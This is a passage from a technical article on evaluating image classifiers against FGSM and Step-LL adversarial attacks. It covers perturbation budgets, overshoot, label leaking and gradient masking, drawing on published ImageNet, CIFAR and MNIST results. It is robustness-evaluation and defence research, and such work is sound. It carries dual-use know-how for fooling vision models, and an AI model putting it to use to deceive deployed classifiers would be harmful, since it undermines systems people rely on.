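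A smaller discrepancy comes from dividing by 256 instead of 255. Tramèr and colleagues wrote their ImageNet budget as 16/256, or 0.0625, which is 15.94 levels on the 0-to-255 scale instead of 16. Rounding 8/255 to 0.031 has a similar effect, giving 7.9 levels instead of 8. *Auto-ART* treats 0.031 and 8/255 as equal, but RobustBench marks the entries that used 0.031. The difference is tiny, but it could affect the ranking of networks with close scores. In late 2020, one network tested at 0.031 had 53.57% robust accuracy and ranked just above a network with 53.51% at the full 8/255.

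These fractions of a level matter again when the attacker saves the image, because a file holds only whole levels. Rounding to the nearest level turns a change of 15.94 into 16, slightly over the stated budget. Cutting off the decimals instead makes increases smaller than decreases. A value of 100 that should rise to 115.94 becomes 115, a change of 15, while one that should fall to 84.06 becomes 84, a change of 16. If the original values were whole levels, rounding erases a change of 0.25/255. A tester who wants results for real image files should choose ε as a whole number of levels, round the attacked image, and classify the rounded version.

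### Why a larger budget may not help a single step

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an undefended Inception v3 with perturbation budgets (ε) from 2 to 128, using all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. FGSM halved the network's top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to ε = 32 and slowly fell to almost zero at ε = 128. The researchers attribute this fall to noise that had made the images unrecognisable to people as well, so it is not evidence that FGSM had become better at finding adversarial examples.

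FGSM changes every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, unless clipping reduces the change. If the loss rises and then falls in the direction of the step, FGSM can skip smaller perturbations that would cause a misclassification and produce an image that the classifier labels correctly.

This overshoot cannot happen on a linear classifier unless clipping bends the path. Along a straight line, each wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit changes at a constant rate. A wrong class that starts behind and overtakes the true class must be gaining on it, so it stays ahead at every longer distance. But a single rectified linear unit can break this rule. Suppose that after a step of $t$ levels the rival's logit minus the true class's logit is

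$$m(t) = -1 + 0.5t - \max(0,\ t - 4).$$

The classifier is wrong when $m(t)$ is positive.

| Step $t$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m(t)$ | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

With a budget of 8, FGSM tests only $t = 8$ and misses the error it would find with a budget of 4.

Results for Step-LL show that this happens on real networks. In Kurakin and colleagues' training study, the undefended Inception v3 had 27.2% accuracy at a budget of 8 but 29.5% at 16. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because every perturbed image allowed at 8 is also allowed at 16. On at least 2.3% of the 50,000 images, the shorter step must have succeeded and the longer one failed. Iter-LL, which takes many small steps, reduced the accuracy of an undefended Inception v3 from 1.8% to 0.7% over the same range. A multi-step attack can turn back or stop early, and the researchers observed that such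 attacks did not always finish at the edge of the budget.

To account for overshoot, the tester can compute the gradient once, try several step lengths up to ε, and count the attack as successful if any of them works. Each extra length needs only a forward pass. With ε = 8 and whole pixel values, the line contains only eight altered images, so the tester can try them all. The test should also include the original image, in case the classifier gets it wrong and the attack corrects the mistake. If Kurakin and colleagues had combined their Step-LL results in this way, accuracy at ε = 16 would have been 27.2% or lower. Goodfellow and colleagues varied the step length for one MNIST digit and found that the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, so overshoot does not affect every image. Testing more lengths still explores only one direction.

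A larger perturbation is more useful when the image will change after the attack. Kurakin and colleagues printed FGSM images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs, using about 100 images in each experiment. Before printing, accuracy was between 30% and 37% at every ε from 2 to 16. On the photographs, it was 54.5% at ε = 2 and 36.4% at ε = 16. Larger perturbations also transfer better. When the researchers doubled ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled a second network rose by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the original network rose by less than 1%.

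### Testing at several budgets

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that evaluations should report the whole robustness–perturbation curve, which shows the share of images that remain correctly classified as the permitted change grows. A single budget gives only one point on this curve. If a measured curve rises, the attack has missed some adversarial images that the larger budget allows.

Some budgets should be small enough to separate weak classifiers. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran AutoAttack on face-recognition networks with defences meant to protect their training data. At a budget of 0.031, robust accuracy was zero for an undefended ResNet-152 and all four defended versions, so they could not be ranked. The researchers also tested at 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. The last two are useful for comparing how sensitive the networks are,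 but they are well below one pixel level, and an 8-bit file could not store changes that small.

The tester also needs a budget large enough to destroy the image. With ε = 128 on the 0-to-255 scale, an attacker could turn every image into the same uniform grey, because 0 can rise to 128 and 255 can fall to it. The classifier would then give every image the same answer. On CIFAR-10, whose test set has 1,000 images in each of ten classes, at most 10% of those answers could be right. If a classifier appears to keep 40% accuracy at this budget, the attack has failed to find errors that must exist.

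FGSM is not designed to turn an image grey and may overshoot, so after a high score at 128 the tester needs to run a multi-step attack before drawing any conclusion about the defence. A working multi-step attack should succeed on nearly every image at a much smaller perturbation size. *SDM* (2026) reports that APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had a success rate of 31.8% at 4/255, 57.3% at 8/255, 92.9% at 16/255 and 99.6% at 24/255 on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier.

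In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), the curve exposed a problem with attacks on classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Against a VGG-16, the effect of APGD did not increase steadily with ε. The paper traces such failures to the limited precision of computer arithmetic, which can round the gradient of a very confident network to zero. In a related test with PGD, a ResNet-20 had a gradient of exactly zero at the first step for all 500 filled and all 500 empty bubbles. When the gradient is zero, FGSM returns the image unchanged at any ε, so its accuracy curve stays flat even when ε is large enough to destroy the picture.

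### Random budgets in training

The choice of ε also affects what a network learns from adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues observed that networks trained on ImageNet with one fixed ε became robust only at that value. A likely reason is that a single-step attack changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, so the network is not trained on smaller changes. Testing such a network only at the ε used in training would exaggerate its robustness, because an image misclassified at ε = 4 also counts as a failure when changes of up to 8 are allowed.

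"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" draws a new ε for each training image by sampling from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at two standard deviations, and taking the absolute value. This gives values from 0 to 16, with an average of about 5.8 and roughly 72% below 8. A network trained on Step-LL images with these values of ε had between 73.5% and 74.5% accuracy under Step-LL at ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16, but multi-step attacks still broke it.

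Researchers still train with random budgets. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) leaves the image unaltered in a share $M/(M+N)$ of the draws and otherwise chooses among $N$ non-zero budgets with equal probability. Increasing $M$ makes the model train on more clean images.

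## How strong the two attacks are against undefended classifiers

In measurements from 2016 and 2017, FGSM and Step-LL each raised the error rate of undefended ImageNet classifiers from about 20% to between 50% and 70% at a budget of 16. The multi-step form of Step-LL raised it to nearly 100% within the same budget, so the single-step attacks missed many adversarial examples. Published results differ on which single-step attack is stronger, and most of the possible reasons are untested.

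### Error rates by network

The table lists white-box error rates, which include images that the network already got wrong.

| Source | Year | Network and data | Attack | ε | Images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | Softmax classifier, MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 (0-to-1 scale) | 10,000 | 99.9% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | Maxout network, MNIST | FGSM | 0.25 (0-to-1 scale) | 10,000 | 89.4% |
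| Goodfellow and colleagues | 2014 | Convolutional maxout network, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.1 (preprocessed) | 10,000 | 87.15% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 2016 | Inception v3, two copies, ImageNet | FGSM | 16 levels | 1,000 | 65% and 66% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 2016 | Inception v4, ImageNet | FGSM | 16 levels | 1,000 | 62% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | 2016 | Inception v3, ImageNet | Step-LL | 16 levels | 50,000 | 70.5% |
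| Tramèr and colleagues | 2017 | Inception v3, ImageNet | Step-LL | 15.94 levels | 10,000 | 69.6% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2017 | Inception v4, ImageNet | Step-LL | 15.94 levels | 10,000 | 60.2% |
| Tramèr and colleagues | 2017 | Inception ResNet v2, ImageNet | Step-LL | 15.94 levels | 10,000 | 50.7% |

The softmax classifier is a linear model with ten outputs. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions. When FGSM fooled them, both maxout networks gave their wrong answers an average probability of about 97%.

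The MNIST rates are high partly because the budget is large, at about 64 levels out of 255. In *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018) saved snapshots of an ordinarily trained network throughout training, computed FGSM images on each snapshot, and tested the best version of the network on all of them. For LeNet, a small MNIST network, accuracy on the most damaging snapshot's images at each ε was 93.2% at ε = 0.1, 56.0% at 0.2 and 11.9% at 0.3. On ImageNet, by contrast, Kurakin and colleagues report an FGSM error rate of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

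Vivek and colleagues found that accuracy fell as low as 12.2% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 7.1% for a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100 at the modern CIFAR budget of 8/255. Each figure is the worst over many snapshots, so FGSM computed on the final network alone may have reduced accuracy less.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of attack. Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 had similar error rates on clean images, 22.0% and 19.6%, but Step-LL caused 19 percentage points more errors on Inception v3. Kurakin and colleagues tested the effect of size by training versions of Inception v3 with between half and twice the usual number of filters per layer. Without adversarial training, an intermediate size kept the largest share of its clean accuracy under attack.

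The error rates in the table come from older networks, none of which is a vision transformer, a design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The rates differ so much, even among related Inception networks, that none of them is a reliable estimate for a classifier built in 2026.

### FGSM compared with Step-LL

On ImageNet, Step-LL looks stronger at first sight. Kurakin and colleagues give these top-1 accuracies for undefended Inception v3 networks:

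| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Step-LL | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Accuracy is 7 to 12 percentage points lower under Step-LL than under FGSM, but the rows come from different checkpoints. The FGSM row describes a network after 90,000 training steps, whereas the researchers' networks tended to reach their best accuracy after 130,000 to 150,000. Fully trained copies had an error rate of 65% to 66% under FGSM at ε = 16, which reduces Step-LL's lead to about 5 points. Those error rates were measured on only 1,000 images, so sampling error alone is about 3 points either way.

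Small differences in training can also shift the result by this much. In the experiment behind the FGSM row, the researchers trained two more networks on images with random noise. The noise gave no protection, and FGSM at ε = 16 reduced these networks to 31.8% and 32.7% accuracy, versus 36.7% for the network trained without noise. Step-LL's lead on Inception v3 therefore only suggests that it is the stronger attack there.

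On Inception v4 the order reverses, with FGSM causing errors on 62% of images and Step-LL on 60.2%. These figures come from separately trained copies of the model, and the gap is within sampling error. FGSM caused more top-5 errors than Step-LL on both models, with 46% against about 43% on Inception v3 and 40% against about 31% on Inception v4. The nine-point gap on Inception v4 is too large to be sampling error, but differences between the trained copies could still explain it.

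Vivek and colleagues avoided the checkpoint problem by running FGSM and its least-likely-class and random-target versions on the same networks. FGSM reduced accuracy the most over a wide range of ε on all three normally trained networks: the WideResNet on CIFAR-100, the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and LeNet on MNIST. They show the results as curves, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

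Most points on those curves also come from images transferred from earlier snapshots, not from white-box attacks on the final network. Some of FGSM's lead could come from its images transferring better. When Tramèr and colleagues transferred several attacks, including Step-LL, to their defended networks, the FGSM images had the highest success rates.

The evidence therefore suggests that FGSM is the stronger attack on MNIST and the two CIFAR datasets, but it doesn't establish which is stronger on ImageNet. Testers have to run both attacks to find out which is stronger on a particular network.

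### Possible reasons for the difference

The logit analysis establishes that the two attacks are identical on a correctly classified image when there are two classes and that either can be stronger when there are more, but everything else is conjecture.

Step-LL compares best with FGSM on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, even though more classes might be expected to weaken it by adding rivals that are easier to reach than its target. In a related experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues took one gradient step from random noise towards a chosen CIFAR-10 class. The step produced that class every time for frogs and trucks but only 24.7% of the time for aeroplanes. They thought the success rate might fall with more classes, because the step could accidentally raise the score of some other class. That would still count as a success for an attacker who wants any wrong answer.

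Similarity between classes might explain this, although the top-5 results count against it. For an image of a sled dog, the most likely wrong classes are other sled dogs, and a network probably recognises them by many of the same features. Changing the pixels would then move their logits together, so the gap between them would close slowly. An aeroplane's logit depends on different features and might catch up faster despite starting lower. If so, FGSM would mostly change the predicted breed, and the true class should usually stay among the top five. But FGSM caused more top-5 errors than Step-LL.

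FGSM's direction depends on how the network divides probability among the wrong classes, so high confidence alone need not spoil it. Inception v3 is normally trained with label smoothing, which gives every wrong class a small, equal share of the target probability. If the trained network also spreads its leftover probability evenly over the 999 wrong classes, FGSM pushes towards all of them instead of towards one likely alternative, while Step-LL still pushes towards a single class. One could test whether this affects the attacks' strength by training the same network with and without label smoothing and running both attacks on each version.

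### How much the single-step attacks miss

Multi-step attacks show how many adversarial examples the single-step attacks fail to find. The basic iterative method repeats FGSM in steps of one pixel level, and Iter-LL uses steps of the same size. At ε = 16, Kurakin and colleagues ran each for 20 steps. Subtracting top-1 from top-5 accuracy shows where the true class ended up in Inception v3's ranking:

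| Attack | Gradients | True class first | Second to fifth | Sixth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.4% | 15.6% | 6.0% |
| FGSM | 1 | 35% | 19% | 46% |
| Step-LL | 1 | 29.5% | 27.7% | 42.8% |
| Basic iterative | 20 | 22% | 2% | 76% |
| Iter-LL | 20 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The FGSM and multi-step rows come from the same network and 1,000 images each, while the other two rows come from the full validation set. Iter-LL fooled the network on nearly every image, so the images on which FGSM failed had adversarial examples within the budget that FGSM did not find.

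The basic iterative method, with 20 steps, also left 22% of images correctly classified, and it is unclear why. Where it succeeded, it nearly always pushed the true class out of the top five, so it seems to have stopped making progress on the remaining images. At smaller budgets, Step-LL reduced top-1 accuracy about as much as the basic method did. At ε = 4, for instance, Step-LL left 27.2% accuracy and the basic method, with five steps, left 28.1%. The basic method reduced top-5 accuracy far more, to 34.8% compared with 55.6% for Step-LL.

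Step-LL is limited because it uses only one gradient, taken at the original image, to close the largest gap between logits. Tramèr and colleagues found that recomputing the gradient once, halfway through the attack, raised the error rate from 69.6% to 86.3% on Inception v3, from 60.2% to 78.5% on Inception v4, and from 50.7% to 69.9% on Inception ResNet v2. R+Step-LL, which also uses only one gradient but takes a random half-step first, raised the rate on Inception v3 to 80.0%.

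Raising ε from 2 to 4 also strengthened Iter-LL more than Step-LL. Accuracy fell from 23.3% to 5.5% under Iter-LL, but only from 30.8% to 27.2% under Step-LL.

With many steps, a distant target may become an advantage. Iter-LL keeps the same target throughout, so successive steps tend to reinforce one another. If another class becomes more probable than the true one, the next step mainly raises the target relative to that class instead. The basic method has no fixed target, and the classes it raises most can change from step to step. This difference follows from the formulas, but it is a conjecture that it explains Iter-LL's higher success rate.

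Tramèr and colleagues also compared Step-LL with a multi-step attack on 1,000 images. Step-LL raised the undefended Inception v3's loss to only about 19% of the level the multi-step attack reached. This ratio doesn't measure how many images each attack fooled, because the loss keeps rising after the answer is wrong. The two attacks' perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. If both attacks had changed every pixel value by the full ε, they would have moved about 57% of the values in the same direction, compared with 50% by chance.

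### Are networks as linear as FGSM assumes?

Goodfellow and colleagues took FGSM's success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. When they varied ε for one MNIST digit, the logits rose and fell in nearly straight lines. They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a less linear design whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. FGSM still raised its error rate to 55.4%, but its average confidence in those errors was only 1.2%.

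Different classifiers also often made the same mistake on FGSM images computed on a maxout network. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the RBF network and the maxout network, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the idea that deep networks partly resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data.

MNIST results from Tramèr and colleagues point the same way. For five undefended networks, they measured FGSM's error rate and how much of a strong multi-step attack's loss FGSM achieved:

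| Network | Share of multi-step loss | FGSM error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, convolutional | 17% | 64.7% |
| B without input dropout, convolutional | 23% | 75.7% |
| C, convolutional | 25% | 81.8% |
| B, convolutional | 25% | 85.0% |
| D, fully connected | 49% | 92.4% |

FGSM caused the most errors on network D, which the researchers describe as very close to linear. The pattern is consistent, but it comes from only five networks, and the two columns would be related anyway because a higher loss usually means more errors.

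Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption that a network is linear between an image and its FGSM version. A network built from rectified linear units is linear within many small regions, and its slope can change only where a unit switches between zero and a positive output. Their algorithm, ExactLine, finds every such point on the line between two images. They applied it to lines from MNIST and CIFAR-10 images to FGSM versions that the network classified differently. If the network were strictly linear over that distance, the line would stay within one region.

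The lines crossed many regions. For ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line towards a random perturbation of the same size, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The gradient along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that their results falsify the central assumption of the linear explanation.

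They have refuted its strict form for the networks they tested, but FGSM doesn't need a strictly linear network. The change in loss from a step $\eta$ is

$$J(x + \eta, y) - J(x, y) = \int_0^1 \nabla_x J(x + t\eta, y) \cdot \eta \, dt,$$

so the loss rises whenever the gradient points along the step on average, even if it varies a great deal. A gradient that grew to 3.5 times its original size without changing direction would differ from the original by 250%, and FGSM's direction would still be correct. The count of regions is hard to interpret as well, because some crossings barely change the slope. An FGSM step is also designed to change the network's output, whereas the effects of random changes mostly cancel out. It may cross more regions simply because it changes the units' inputs more.

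The evidence better fits a weaker version of the linear explanation, in which the gradient at the original image is often good enough to find an error but is a poor guide to the worst image within the budget. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same lines in networks trained to be robust. This is compatible with the idea that linearity causes vulnerability, because a signed step does little damage to a linear model with small weights, so a network can be both more linear and more robust.

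## Why a classifier trained on FGSM can score better under attack than on clean images

FGSM lowers the accuracy of undefended classifiers, even if it misses many adversarial examples, but it can raise the accuracy of a classifier trained on FGSM images. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 this way and found that FGSM raised its accuracy from 76.6% to as much as 88.7%. They concluded that the network could infer the true label from the perturbation, and called this label leaking. Step-LL doesn't use the true label, so it avoids this error, but it can still greatly overstate a network's robustness.

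### The ImageNet experiment

Each training batch contained 32 ImageNet photographs. At every step, the researchers replaced 16 of them with adversarial versions. They found it important to mix clean and adversarial images in each batch when a network uses batch normalisation. With $m$ images in the batch, $k$ of them adversarial, the training loss was

$$\frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} L(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{\text{adversarial}} L(x'_i, y_i)\right).$$

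They set λ to 0.3, so the adversarial half of the batch had only 23% of the total weight. Training ran for about 150,000 iterations, the first 10,000 on clean images alone, and ε varied at random between 0 and 16 levels. They trained one network on FGSM images and another on Step-LL images, then tested each with the attack used in its training:

| Attack in training and test | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
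|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Step-LL | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The FGSM row can't show the network's robust accuracy. The original image lies within every budget, so accuracy on the worst image in the budget can't exceed clean accuracy. At ε = 8, FGSM must have corrected the network's answer on at least 12.1% of the images, which is more than half of those the network got wrong when they were clean.

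### How the label gets into the image

Kurakin and colleagues' explanation works as follows:

1. FGSM computes the gradient of the loss on the true label, so a different label would generally produce a different perturbation of the same image.
2. The sign function turns the gradient into a pattern of +ε and −ε. Because the attack takes only one step, the pattern is simple and predictable, as with the 3s and 7s in logistic regression.
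3. Training pairs the altered image with the true label, so the network can lower its loss by associating the pattern with the label.
4. In the test, FGSM uses the true label again. The pattern then helps the network classify even images that it would otherwise get wrong.

A linear two-class model cannot benefit from this, because FGSM always lowers its score for the true class. A deep network can, because it may respond to the full step differently from what the gradient predicts. Suppose that after a step of $t$ levels, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit is

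$$s(t) = -0.5 - 0.25t + \max(0,\ t - 4).$$

| Step $t$ | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s(t)$ | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The network misclassifies the original image, and the gradient correctly indicates that a small step will increase the loss. But after a full step of 8 levels, the network classifies the image correctly.

Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked if and only if the network correctly classifies the adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies a corresponding image made without it. A tester who uses predicted-label FGSM for the second image can find leaks only where the network misclassifies the clean image, because the two adversarial images are identical when the predicted label is the true one.

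The target class in Step-LL comes from the network's output, so the perturbation depends only on the image and the weights and adds no outside information about the true label. Even if the network learned to recognise the target class from the perturbation, that would directly rule out only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Label leaking also disappeared when the researchers used multi-step attacks, presumably because these attacks produce perturbations that are more varied and harder to predict. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* reports that Madry and colleagues also found no label leaking in networks trained with PGD.

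### A direct test with random labels

Kurakin and colleagues inferred this mechanism from accuracy figures. He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it more directly in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with FGSM until catastrophic overfitting set in. They then gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation for that label, and counted how often the network predicted it. Random labels match a network's predictions on clean images about 10% of the time, and a working FGSM attack should lower that rate. Instead, the network trained at ε = 8/255 predicted the random label about 40% of the time, and the one trained at 16/255 did so over 90% of the time, which means that the label used to compute the perturbation almost completely determined its prediction.

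Much of this ability depended on a small part of the network. A ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had 75.9% clean accuracy and 99.3% accuracy under FGSM. Removing one of the 64 channels in its first layer reduced accuracy under FGSM to 13.0% but changed clean accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

These results show that a network can learn to recognise the label in an FGSM perturbation, but the 2016 ImageNet network may not have done so to the same extent, because half of its training images were clean and it had to distinguish 1,000 classes. He and colleagues also trained with a fixed ε, whereas Kurakin and colleagues varied it.

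*SORA* emphasizes that fixed step size more. It reports that a network trained with FGSM at ε = 8/255 had high accuracy against FGSM at 6/255 but much lower accuracy at 2/255. It calls this "epsilon overfitting" and recommends varying the step size during training. But variation alone doesn't always prevent the problem. The ImageNet network was trained with random values of ε and still scored higher under attack than on clean images at all four values tested.

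Using several steps does not guarantee protection either. When He and colleagues trained networks with PGD at a budget of 16/255, robust accuracy collapsed if each step was 12/255 or larger, and adding more steps did not prevent this. They attribute the collapse to the same shortcut, although their random-label test covered only networks trained with FGSM.

### Which images to train on

Kurakin and colleagues also compared several single-step methods for producing training images. They tested these networks with FGSM after 90,000 iterations:

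| Training images | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| Evening out the probabilities | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Step-LL | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |

The network trained on true-label FGSM scores highest under attack, but label leaking inflates its scores, and it has the lowest clean accuracy in the table. The researchers therefore recommend training with Step-LL or its random-target version.

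Training on predicted-label FGSM images gave almost no protection, even though predicted-label FGSM differs from ordinary FGSM only on misclassified images. Kurakin and colleagues don't explain the result. *PixelDefend* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers with generative models, used predicted labels in adversarial training to prevent label leaking. The ImageNet result suggests that using predicted labels can also remove most of the benefit of training on FGSM images.

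### Rising accuracy without true labels in training

The Step-LL row shows a smaller anomaly, with accuracy under FGSM rising from 72.9% at ε = 2 to 76.2% at ε = 8. A larger budget should never raise accuracy. Kurakin and colleagues attribute such rises to label leaking. But in another of their experiments, a network trained on Step-LL images also improved under Step-LL, from 73.8% at ε = 2 to 76.1% at ε = 8. Step-LL doesn't use the true label, so at least some of the rise must have another cause.

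Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, offer one. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL images and measured these accuracies:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 88.3% | 90.7% |
| FGSM | 86.0% | 95.2% |

Clean accuracy was 92.3%, so FGSM at ε = 16 improved the network's score even though none of its training attacks had used a true label. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also found higher accuracy under FGSM than on clean images, for networks trained on either FGSM or least-likely-class images. Starting the training attacks from a random point helped prevent this effect.

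Na and colleagues compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradient at the FGSM image, using 128 images and a 20-layer network. For perturbations of roughly 1 to 3 levels, the two gradients had a slightly negative correlation on average. Moving further in the original direction could then lower the loss instead of raising it, as in the second half of the numerical example above. The correlation was small and varied a lot between images, so this evidence is only suggestive. The gradients at Step-LL and FGSM images were also very similar, which may explain why training on one attack affected the response to the other.

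The two explanations are compatible. A reversed gradient can explain why a step meant to raise the loss lowers it instead. FGSM's use of the true label can explain why this corrects images that the network got wrong, since FGSM tries to move the image away from the true class and a reversal would move it towards that class. Step-LL doesn't use the true label, and in Na and colleagues' results it never raised accuracy above the clean figure.

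Papers also define "label leaking" differently. The 2021 survey uses the term when accuracy is higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, while Vivek and colleagues use it when accuracy is higher at a larger ε than at a smaller one. Vivek and colleagues' definition allows for label leaking under Step-LL, but Kurakin and colleagues' test requires an attack that uses the true label.

### Label leaking in the 2014 MNIST network

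Goodfellow and colleagues trained the first network on FGSM, a maxout network for MNIST, with equal weight on clean and FGSM images. Its error rate under FGSM at ε = 0.25 was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for a maxout network without adversarial training. Kurakin and colleagues later re-examined the trained network and found that it leaked labels too, with a peak of 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3.

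This barely affects the 2014 result. Even if all 79 leaks had occurred at ε = 0.25 and each counted as an error, the error rate would rise only to about 18.7%. Leaking was also hard to notice because the network misclassified only about 0.8% of clean digits. Correcting all of those errors would have raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, and the attack caused far more errors than that. The ImageNet network misclassified 23.4% of clean images, so its score had much more room to rise.

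### What to use in the test

Kurakin and colleagues advise against evaluating robustness with FGSM or any other attack that uses the true label. They prefer to use FGSM with the network's predicted label instead. This attack can't reveal the true label of an image that the network misclassifies, but it is identical to ordinary FGSM on correctly classified images, because the predicted and true labels are the same.

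Using the predicted label can remove the suspicious result without revealing the network's weakness, as it would have done for He and colleagues' ResNet-18. That network's accuracy was 75.9% on clean images and 99.3% under FGSM, so FGSM fooled it on only 0.7% of the images. Predicted-label FGSM makes the same perturbations to the images that the network classified correctly without an attack, so it would leave at least 75.2% accuracy. That score looks plausible for a very robust network, but this network's accuracy under PGD was 0.1%.

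Step-LL changes the perturbation on correctly classified images as well, so it can find errors that both versions of FGSM miss. But it isn't consistently the stronger attack on adversarially trained networks. Vivek and colleagues took the three network designs on which they had compared the attacks without a defence, and adversarially trained each one separately with FGSM, Step-LL and a random-target version of FGSM. Of the three attacks, FGSM did the most damage to every trained network. They therefore chose FGSM for their own training method, despite Kurakin and colleagues' warning about label leaking.

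The two groups disagree partly because they ran the attacks differently. Kurakin and colleagues computed FGSM on the finished network, which had learned to respond to those perturbations. Vivek and colleagues mostly used images computed on snapshots saved earlier in training, and the earlier snapshots produced more damaging images. An early snapshot may not yet produce the patterns that the finished network has learned to respond to, so its FGSM images could remain effective. The number of classes also differed, with 10 or 100 in the experiments by Vivek and colleagues and 1,000 on ImageNet.

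Which attack is stronger can also depend on the budget. On Na and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, FGSM caused more errors than Step-LL at ε = 2 but fewer at ε = 16. On an MNIST network they also trained with Step-LL images, FGSM reduced accuracy slightly more at ε = 0.3, to 94.5% compared with 96.7% under Step-LL. A tester who dropped FGSM to avoid label leaking would therefore miss some real errors. Running both attacks keeps those errors in the score, and counting an image as robust only if the network also classifies the clean version correctly prevents the score from exceeding clean accuracy.

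FGSM and Step-LL both use only the gradient at the original image. Adversarial training can make that gradient a poor predictor of how the loss changes elsewhere within the perturbation limit, which is a form of gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues' Step-LL-trained network had about 74% accuracy at ε = 16 under Step-LL, which doesn't use the true label and so can't leak it, but only 1.5% under Iter-LL. Multi-step attacks with small steps are the better remedy because they avoid label leaking and also find errors that both single-step attacks miss.

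## Why single-step attacks fail on classifiers trained against them

Training on single-step images can make single-step attacks fail without making a classifier robust, because it can produce gradient masking. The Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues trained on Step-LL images withstood Step-LL at every budget they tested, but Iter-LL broke it:

| Network | Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
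|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Step-LL | Step-LL | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Trained on Step-LL | Iter-LL | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Undefended | Iter-LL | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained on Step-LL | Basic iterative | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| Undefended | Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Iter-LL reduced the trained network's accuracy to 29.1% even at ε = 2, where it takes only two or three steps of one level each. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one at every budget. A deeper version of the network scored a little higher under Step-LL, between 74.4% and 75.7%. The researchers also tried training on multi-step images, but this did not improve robustness and lowered accuracy on clean images. They suggested that much larger networks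 might be necessary.

### Two ways to reach a low training loss

Single-step training uses the FGSM or Step-LL image in place of the worst image within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a sufficiently flexible network $h$ can then reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that the loss is low on every image within the budget. Or it can develop a loss surface on which the attack picks a harmless image while far worse ones remain:

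$$L(h(x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}), y) \ll \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(h(x'), y).$$

Training against a single-step attack can weaken the attack instead of making the network robust, because the attack uses the gradient of the network being trained. Each weight update changes both the attack and the network's response to it, so a low training loss can mean either that the network is robust or that the attack has become weaker.

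A made-up classifier with two classes and one pixel value shows how a gradient can mislead. Suppose that after a change of $v$ levels, the true class's logit minus its rival's is

$$s(v) = 3 + 0.75v - 2\max(-1, \min(1, v)).$$

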